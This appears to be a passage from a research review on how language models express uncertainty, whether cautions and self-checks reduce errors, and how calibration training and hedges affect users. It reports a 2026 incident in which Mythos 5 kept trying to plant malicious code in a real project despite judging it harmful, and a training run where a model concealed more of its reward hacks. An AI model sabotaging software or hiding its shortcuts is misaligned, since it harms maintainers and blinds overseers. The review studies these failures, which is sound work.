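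The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, but later ones also tend to proceed when they should ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model must find it among 24. When asked separately for probabilities over the pieces, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 spread them more widely for vaguer instructions. During the task, they requested clarification on only 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions.

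If the model had asked a question whenever these probabilities were spread out, it would have avoided some mistakes, but not all. When the set contained other pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, while the measured uncertainty barely changed. A model can therefore fail to ask because it isn't uncertain enough, or be uncertain and place a piece anyway.

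### Judgements and actions in agents

A related gap appears in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concerns a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked separately, the model increasingly replied that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed replay, even with 16 such additions. Six of the seven models tested showed a gap of this kind, though its extent depended on how the question was worded.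 A model that doubts a fact may lack the information to judge correctly, and it can abstain or look the fact up. Mythos 5, however, could judge the action correctly when asked, so better calibration would not have stopped it.

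## Whether caution placed before an answer makes the answer better

Withholding an answer prevents an error only by leaving the question unanswered. Caution before the answer, whether in the prompt, the first words of the reply or the reasoning, could improve the answer itself, but only if it makes true words more likely than false ones.

### Phrases of doubt and phrases of certainty

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added an unfinished phrase to a trivia question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and had a language model complete it. They tried 50 phrases on each of four sets of questions, three with 200 questions and one with 53. They mainly tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

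Accuracy averaged 47% when the phrase placed before the answer expressed doubt and 40% when it expressed certainty. On one trivia set, GPT-3 got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that presuppose that the next words are true lowered accuracy the most. On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases.

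With no added phrase, GPT-3 got 63% right on that same trivia set, so the tentative phrase did worse than the plain question. Across all four sets and six models, only six of the 50 phrases did significantly better than the plain question. The experiment is stronger evidence that certainty lowered accuracy than that doubt raised it.

Zhou and colleagues also found no sign that expressing doubt raised the probability GPT-3 gave to correct answers. In three of the four sets, when it answered correctly, it gave the right answer a slightly lower probability after a doubtful phrase than after a certain one. Their explanation draws on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. In its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's"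 appear 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who can help often reply tentatively, perhaps to be polite. GPT-3 may have continued each phrase the way such text usually continues. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the Pile is not GPT-3's own training data.

Percentages had a similar effect. Accuracy tended to peak when the phrase gave a figure between 70% and 90%, and to drop at 100%. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. The stated percentage was also a poor guide to accuracy. After "I'm 90% sure it's", 57% of answers on the trivia set were correct.

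The gap was smaller in GPT-4, the newest model in the experiment, at 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty. In current models, confident wording in a prompt seems to make the model more likely to go along with a false statement from the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with requests for study material that contained a false statement. The models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. GPT-3 had a different problem, because the trivia questions contained no false statement.

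### Instructions to be careful

A false detail in a question is a good test of a cautionary instruction because the researchers know exactly what the model should doubt. Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 300 medical questions, each with one invented term, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes two rounds of testing. In the first, six models received the questions without further guidance. In the second, the prompt warned that the information might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) reports that the prompt also told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

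Without the caution, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). One described the non-existent Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. With the caution, the rate across the six models was about 45%.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 20 models received prepared clinical instructions with and without a brief safety reminder.

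| | What counts as a failure | Without caution | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accepting an invented detail | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Accepting an invented detail | 65% | 7.67% |
| 20 models together | A potentially harmful choice | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The cautionary reminder in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models, though about six in ten such choices remained. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but much better with the reminder, so a model's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to how it will respond to a warning.

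For GPT-5, the caution prevented almost nine in ten of the failures. In those cases the model could treat the term as doubtful but did so only when prompted. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, found a simple form of the same problem in small models without assistant training. They put a false statement, such as a wrong capital, into a 31-line text and then asked about it. The largest of their Pythia models repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases, though it answered the same questions correctly without the text. The prompt included examples that told the model to answer only from the text, so it was partly following instructions. A wrong statement in the prompt can evidently override a fact that the model would otherwise give, and a caution about the prompt might lead the model to give that fact instead.

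However, the medical results don't show how often the caution makes a model question rare diseases that exist. Every case contained an invented term, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar word would get a perfect score. To measure how often real diseases are questioned, researchers would also have to test the caution on cases with only genuine details.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers

A cautionary prompt can lower the number of errors without improving any answer. With $s$ again the share of questions that the model answers and $a$ its accuracy on them, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer is

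$$W = s\,(1-a)$$

Caution can reduce $W$ by raising $a$, which is what users would hope for, or just by lowering $s$.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, giving GPT-4o the option to abstain cut wrong answers from 36.3% of questions to 13.4%. The model still answered 43.4% of the questions. If it had picked those at random and answered them as accurately as before, it would have gotten 0.434 × 0.363, or 15.8%, of all questions wrong. So about 20 of the 23 percentage points came from answering fewer questions and only 2 or 3 from choosing better which ones to answer, and both effects can occur without any answer improving.

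The "missing" answers are harder to classify in the planted-detail tests. Some are improvements, because declining to interpret an invented blood test is the correct response. But the patient in the question has other symptoms too, and a reply that points out that the test does not exist might stop there without assessing them. That reply avoids the invented detail but is not much use to a doctor. Measuring the benefit of caution would therefore require counting the share of useful replies as well as the share that accepted the invented detail.

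### Errors that lead to further errors

The false statement can also come from the model itself. If a reply names the wrong architect for a building, the next sentence may describe that person's training or other buildings. Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models justify an early wrong answer with further claims that they reject when asked about them separately. This suggests that a model may have the right information but fail to use it because of what it has already written. If so, expressing doubt at the right point could help the model correct its answer.

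Sadi and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment. They gave 200 questions on little-known facts to three models: GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B. From the 600 replies, they kept 111 that stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim based on it. They left out replies in which the model hedged or refused.

The researchers cut off each reply just before the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they inserted a different wrong fact instead. They also asked each question again without showing the model any earlier answer. Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, then counted the later claims that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

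None of the 111 original replies corrected itself. Inserting the correct fact lowered the share of replies with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact lowered it about as much. Among the 97 replies that the model continued in both versions, 45.4% had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

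Shorter output does not explain the fall in errors, since the median continuation was 28 or 29 words long in every version. The model refused to continue 5 times after the correct fact and 12 times after the wrong one, and the researchers treated these refusals as missing data rather than as error-free answers.

When the models received the question on its own, they got 2 of the 111 right. The correct fact had removed every later error in 50 replies, but the models could supply that fact themselves for only one of the 50. So for almost all of these questions, the models lacked the right answer, and an earlier mistake was not what kept them from giving it. No wording before the answer could have produced it, though caution might have led to an abstention or a different guess.

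It is less clear why a second wrong fact should reduce later errors. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any substitution may interrupt a chain of claims that the original fact supported. Some of the later claims may instead be separate inventions, which the model happens to produce less often after a new beginning. The selection of replies probably contributed too, because the researchers kept only those in which a claim built on the error. The original error rate was therefore bound to be close to 100%, and almost any fresh continuation would look better, so the drop from 92.5% to 48.1% may overstate the effect of a repair. The comparison of right and wrong facts does not have this weakness, because the model wrote both continuations anew.

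The result applies to obscure facts, and 72 of the 111 replies came from ALLaM-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues used facts that their models could supply, and with such facts the earlier mistake may well be what prevents a correct answer. Qwen3.6-27B did make later errors in fewer replies with the correct fact (3 of 14) than with the wrong one (7 of 14), but 14 replies are too few to settle whether the correct fact helps.

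### Asking a model to look again

A model can also review a draft before it gives a final answer. Early methods asked it to criticise its own reply and try again. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that this feedback is worse when nobody supplies the correct answers, which an ordinary user does not have.

A model that fails to correct a mistake may be unable to see it, or may be able to and not do it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version the user's message contained it, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui used trivial questions, school mathematics with an inserted error, and harder mathematics with errors that a language model had really made. The gap between the two versions is

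$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that did not reason first. A model with that average that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The direction of this gap is consistent with the finding by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own.

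Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the mistake, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, adding "Wait" raised the share of correct final answers from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

"Wait" is about as general as a caution can be, since it contains no fact and does not point to the mistake. It worked because the models could already do the arithmetic. Tsui's explanation, which resembles the one Zhou and colleagues gave for GPT-3, is that a correction is the likely continuation after "Wait". In ordinary datasets for training assistants, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the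 other.

The 89.3% figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because Tsui planted an error in every reply. Tsui therefore couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Planted errors also differ from the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have caught at least that share in their own text. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, as in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues.

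Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. One version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning text recovered slightly more often from school-mathematics errors in its own reply than from those in the user's message. Reasoning models write "Wait" without prompting. *Pushback in a Haystack* found the word in over 95% of the reasoning texts of two Qwen 3.5 models, but in only 2.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The Qwen models' objections to false statements also dropped least when the user wanted study material instead of a fact check. Writing "Wait" may be the reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

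More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. Qwen3.6-27B reasoned before it answered, but it still produced 21 of the 111 replies in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. When it was asked those 21 questions on their own, it got none right.

### A general warning and a specific check

Warnings such as "wait", "be careful" and "this may contain mistakes" apply equally to every claim in an answer, while a specific check tests one claim. The warning for the Eiffel Tower reply is "please check anything important". A specific check would be to ask the model, "Which building became the tallest in the world in 1930?" The model may well have learned this fact, and the question prompts it to produce the fact without its earlier sentence in the context.

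*Pushback in a Haystack* compares direct questions with ordinary requests, using false statements from a wide range of school and university subjects. The direct questions asked whether a statement was true. In the ordinary requests, a student or professor asked for search terms or papers about it, and the models often helped without objecting. The researchers then made the replies to ordinary requests begin with "Wait a minute", in 500 cases per model and language. The models objected to more of the false statements, and in English some objected as often as they did when asked directly. But they sometimes objected to true statements too, so a general warning makes a model more suspicious, but not always of the right claim.

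In this comparison the user's message contained only one statement to check, whereas a long answer may contain dozens. Suppose that one claim in ten is wrong and that a model judges each claim as well as Gemma 3 27B judged its own trivia answers, where it rejected 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. For every ten claims, it would reject on average 0.32 wrong claims and 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 right ones. About 64% of the rejected claims would then be wrong, compared with 10% of all the claims in the answer. The rejections would be quite a good guide to where the errors are, but the model would miss about two thirds of the errors.

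A check that uses a source or tool outside the model does not have this limit. A search for the world's tallest building in 1930 can find the Chrysler Building whether or not the model could supply the name, and a calculator can catch an arithmetic slip that the model would miss on every rereading. An outside check is probably the only kind that would have produced right answers to the obscure questions in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, where the models could supply 2 facts out of 111. A general warning can still be useful for such questions if it leads the model to run a search.

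## What training rewards, and methods that tie stated confidence to accuracy

Models often answer when they should abstain, and most of their wrong answers contain no hedge. Training plausibly causes both problems, so developers have tried to correct them through training. These methods can reduce the number of errors, or they can leave the errors in place and only make the model's stated confidence more accurate.

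### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. If a guess has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c) \cdot 0 = c$$

and the score for abstaining is 0. Guessing pays whenever $c$ is above 0, even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance is about 1 in 365.

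Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and its guesses on the other 400 are right 10% of the time. It scores 600 if it abstains on those 400 and 640 if it guesses, but guessing also gives users 360 wrong answers. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and HLE, two of the question sets in RiskEval. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and under the rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

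They propose that ordinary tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the earlier abstention rule expressed in terms of the threshold. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points, so the guessing model scores 640 − 360 × 9 = −2,600, while the abstaining one still scores 600. RiskEval showed that stating a penalty in the prompt hardly changes what existing models do, so the proposal would have to work mainly by changing which models developers train and select.

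The errors themselves begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate at this stage to an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. If $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the error rate on the easier task, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

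where $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after this stage. Birthdays follow no pattern. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny and the bound is close to 1, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a very poor imitation of the text. Well-calibrated token probabilities are therefore no protection against errors of this kind. In this bound, good calibration (a small $\delta$) is part of what makes the errors unavoidable.

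The exam argument proves which reply scores best, but it does not measure how much of a model's guessing comes from such scoring. It also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. A test that checks only the final answer gives a hedged guess the same mark as an unhedged one, so the lack of hedges probably has another cause.

### Preference training raises stated confidence

After the imitation stage, developers commonly train a model on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen reply $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected reply $y_r$ by minimising

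$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the score, $x$ the prompt and $\sigma$ a function that turns the difference into a probability. The language model then trains to write replies that score highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two small models before and after this step. The models' stated confidence on common-sense questions varied widely on a scale from 0 to 10 before it, but was mostly near the top afterwards. To find out why, the researchers added random confidence scores to pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently rated the same reply higher when it ended with a confidence score from 7 to 10 than when it ended with one from 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply in a pair had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward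 models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without the scores.

This is good evidence that some reward models score answers higher simply for stating high confidence. It doesn't establish that people do the same, because the human comparisons used to train these models rarely included a confidence score. Some kinds of later training can improve stated confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, while it harmed the calibration of token probabilities. Their comparison starts from models with no assistant training, whereas Leng and colleagues isolated the preference step by starting from models that could already follow instructions.

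### Caution as a style

If a reward model can reward high confidence scores regardless of the answer's quality, another could reward careful wording regardless of quality too. A language model trained with it would learn to sound careful, but would not be rewarded for using careful wording specifically when its answers are wrong.

A control experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows that a model can learn to state confidence levels unrelated to whether its answers are correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the training data consisted of 2,000 trivia answers, each followed by a confidence percentage. For the control, Cacioli shuffled the percentages among the questions. The model fitted the shuffled percentages about as closely as the real ones, so nothing in the training process showed that they were meaningless. On new questions, the confidence stated by the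 model trained on shuffled data had an AUROC of 0.501, which means it was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also stop a model from admitting to a behavior without stopping the behavior. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how the model reported its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

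Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, so the model disclosed fewer of its hacks without committing fewer. In a comparable Google run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably made the model mention hacks less often, though the run was small and Google did not use it for any production model.

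The same thing could happen to hedges, although the run concerned shortcuts rather than doubts about facts. If graders mark replies down for "I'm not sure", it is much easier for a model to avoid the penalty by dropping the phrase than by becoming sure.

### Rewards that score confidence

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate confidence. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

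$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is now the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% confidence earns −0.90, and the same wrong answer at 5% earns almost exactly 0.

If the real chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Under RLCR, the model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right instead of bluffing, and it earns more as that chance rises. But $p^2$ is never negative, so RLCR still rewards guessing if a reply without an answer earns 0.

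Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets from other areas. They rewarded the answer-only version in the table only for correct answers.

| | Wrong answers, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers, other areas | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.7% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 54.6% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
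| Answer-only reward | 35.8% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 56.1% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 34.7% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 56.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 32.8% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 54.3% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Compared with the answer-only reward, RLCR more than halved the calibration error in mathematics and lowered the share of wrong answers by about one percentage point. In the other areas, the share of wrong answers stayed the same. Nearly all of the benefit was therefore in the stated confidence. AUROC also rose, which means that confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

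RLCR still left the model overconfident on hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics set, MinervaMath, than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues trace this to where the model starts. Before training, fewer than 5% of its confidence statements were below 50%, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure on that value is

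$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the raw score behind the probability, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$, and $J$ is the average reward overall. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand answers gets very little push towards writing it more often, even when 30% is correct.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first shows the model examples of low confidence. The base model attempts each question 50 times. The confidence target for each attempt is halfway between the success rate on that question and the result of the attempt, so on a question with a 40% success rate, a right attempt gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. The model learns the confidence figure from every attempt but learns the reasoning only from the right ones. When RLCR followed this step, the calibration error fell further and the share of wrong answers dropped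 by nearly two more points in both groups. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT on its own cut the calibration error from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, because the confidence figures had moved closer to the average accuracy while becoming less useful for finding errors.

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward without using any answer key. In one version, they remove the confidence score from the reply, have the reward model grade what remains as $\hat{r}$, and then compute

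$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

$s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent grades, and $w$ is 2. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average reply and lowers it for a below-average one. Another version retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this version lowered the calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training. The approach is easy to apply because it needs no known answers. But it ties confidence to the reward model's scores, so a persuasive wrong answer can still earn a reward for stating high confidence.

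### Fine-tuning on examples of doubt

A hedge can accurately express a model's uncertainty even when the answer is wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, FUT, that aims only for this kind of accuracy. FUT samples ten answers to each question and measures how often the other answers contradict a given one. It then adds a phrase to the answer from a fixed scale, such as "possible" for a confidence of 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%. The model then trains on its own answers with these phrases added. The method is designed to change the wording of the answers but not their content.

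OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the scale that Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced, where 1 is a perfect match. Prompting the model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions, so errors increased slightly.

In one example, Eikema and colleagues asked who directed "Two of Us". The original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When prompted to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it could not confirm this with absolute certainty. After FUT, it wrote that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. The last reply best reflects the model's lack of a settled answer, but it still doesn't tell the user who directed the film. In the accuracy figures, a reply also counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, even if the reply calls that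 person unlikely to be the director.

FUT depends on the model's answers varying when it is wrong, which doesn't always happen. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer, so FUT would label such errors "certain".

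Cacioli's main experiment on Gemma 3 4B also used repeated answers, but he converted the number of correct answers out of ten into a percentage. To avoid training on false answers, he kept only questions for which the most common answer was correct, and he preregistered this plan and a stopping rule. The result was negative. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model still gave near-maximum confidence almost every time. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to write 95%, the figure in almost all the remaining training data.

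Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change not in the plan. The model now wrote either 5% or 95% on almost every question, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95% and 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5%. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as in the failed version, so training on false answers probably did not cause the drop in accuracy.

In this case the confidence labels improved, but the answers got worse. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model got 428 wrong, nearly all at maximum confidence. The retrained model got about 500 wrong but gave 95% confidence to only about 114 of those wrong answers.

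Accuracy on school and university subjects, which the training had not covered, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Part of this improvement may come from the format of the answers, because the retrained model wrote them in a different format and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The control model trained on shuffled percentages gave readable answers to only 66 of 498 questions. Cacioli treats the improvement as something to replicate.

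### Steering and separate reports

Steering could correct stated confidence without further training. Miao and Ungar found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, so a developer could read the internal accuracy signal with a probe and steer the stated number to match it. In Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli's probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the position, compared with 0.554.

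Steering that starts after the answer can correct only the stated confidence, while steering that starts earlier may also lower accuracy, as it did for Miao and Ungar. Steering also can't make the stated confidence more informative than the probe reading it copies. And it requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, separates the report from the answer in another way. After answering, the model writes an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this account depends only on its honesty, and an admission does not lower the reward for the answer. This avoids the problem in Google's training run, where pressure on the written reasoning led the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. Because the confession comes after the answer, it can help detect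 problems but can't prevent them in that answer. It also works better for misconduct than for ignorance, because a model that took a shortcut may have a record of it in its reasoning, while a model that wrongly believes the Empire State Building overtook the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest structure is unaware of the error and can't report it.

### Rules that act on low confidence

Better labels can reduce errors if something acts on them. Take the retrained Gemma model and withhold every answer at 5%. Users would then see about 498 answers out of 1,000, with 114 errors among them. The original model would have shown them all 1,000 answers, with 428 errors. The price is a fall in right answers from 572 to 384. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per wrong answer, the retrained model and its rule come out ahead when

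$$384 - 114\lambda > 572 - 428\lambda$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ above 0.6. So even a method that raised the error rate can make a system safer once a rule uses its output, provided wrong answers are costly enough.

Meyer and colleagues recommend using low confidence to trigger an outside check, though they did not test such a rule. The confidence that the two models stated along with their answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but these values are uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors. When the researchers asked about the same answers in equivalent words, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A rule using that threshold would have checked those answers under one wording but not the other.

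The rule's next step should depend on the kind of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased each question many times without adding information. They called an error a semantic illusion if some version brought out the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. They used these categories to re-evaluate 14 published methods on two models. Methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions, while confabulations were the hardest to correct, even with outside information.

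Kim and colleagues also found that error-detection methods flagged confident errors less often than replies that already expressed uncertainty. A rule that used such a detector to decide when to search would look up many answers the model had already marked as doubtful and miss many confident mistakes that a search could have caught. Signals from the model's activations detected confabulations better than signals from its output. This favours rules that developers build into a system over rules that users apply to the text they see.

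### Honest uncertainty as a goal

Yona and colleagues (2026), whose argument Terranova and colleagues cite, argue that methods should not be judged only by whether they reduce errors, the test used so far in this section. They say users can trust a model with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly. By that standard, FUT is a success even though OLMo2 made slightly more errors afterwards.

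There is a good case for this view, because some facts follow no pattern, and a model that has not learned them can avoid errors only by staying silent. Silence would also lose some correct answers, since about 110 of the retrained Gemma model's answers at 5% confidence were right. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right may help someone doing a crossword, but a pharmacist should not treat it as an answer. An accurate confidence label lets each of them decide whether to use the guess, whereas a fixed threshold would show it to both or neither. Kim and colleagues add that a confident error is more dangerous than a doubtful one because it gives the reader no reason to check. Of 24 researchers they surveyed who had published on hallucination, 23 agreed that the two kinds of error should be distinguished, though only 4 had done so in their own work.

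Honesty also matters apart from its consequences. A model that confidently gives a different name each time someone asks who directed a film misrepresents what it knows. That is a fault even if the first name is right and misleads no reader about the film.

The view has limits. A hedge can match the model's consistency and still fail to flag a misconception the model repeats. Its meaning also depends on the listener. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, so an honest hedge may no longer be honest once translated. A program that extracts only the answer gets no benefit from the hedge. A developer could also meet a standard of honesty with a model that is usually wrong and admits it. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty, semantic illusions and confabulations separately,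 which would show when a model has replaced confident errors with hedged ones instead of correct answers.

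## How readers respond to doubt about a particular answer

A hedge on a wrong answer prevents harm only if the reader then checks or rejects the answer. Some experiments measure how much people say they believe the model, while others measure what they do with its answers, and the results can differ.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable, while reliance is what a person does with the system's output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour, such as how often people's final answers match the model's.

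Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. The tool splits each reply into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the papers, and marks the claims that have no support. In the experiment, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface with links to source passages for the other. After each task they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. The measure of reliance was how much of the draft survived:

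$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

Here $x$ is the draft, $y$ is the edited text, and LD is the smallest number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$. An unedited draft scores 1, and replacing 50 of 200 words gives 0.75.

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22, p = 0.015). They kept about as much of its text, with reliance at 0.75 and 0.73 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.313). Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new tool may have taken effort that would otherwise have gone into editing, and participants did rate it as less usable.

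The measure may also have missed some caution, because it counts leaving a claim in as reliance even when someone has checked the claim and found it correct. With only 26 people, a modest change in editing could go unnoticed. The study is good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace a measure of behaviour, but weaker evidence that people ignored their own doubts.

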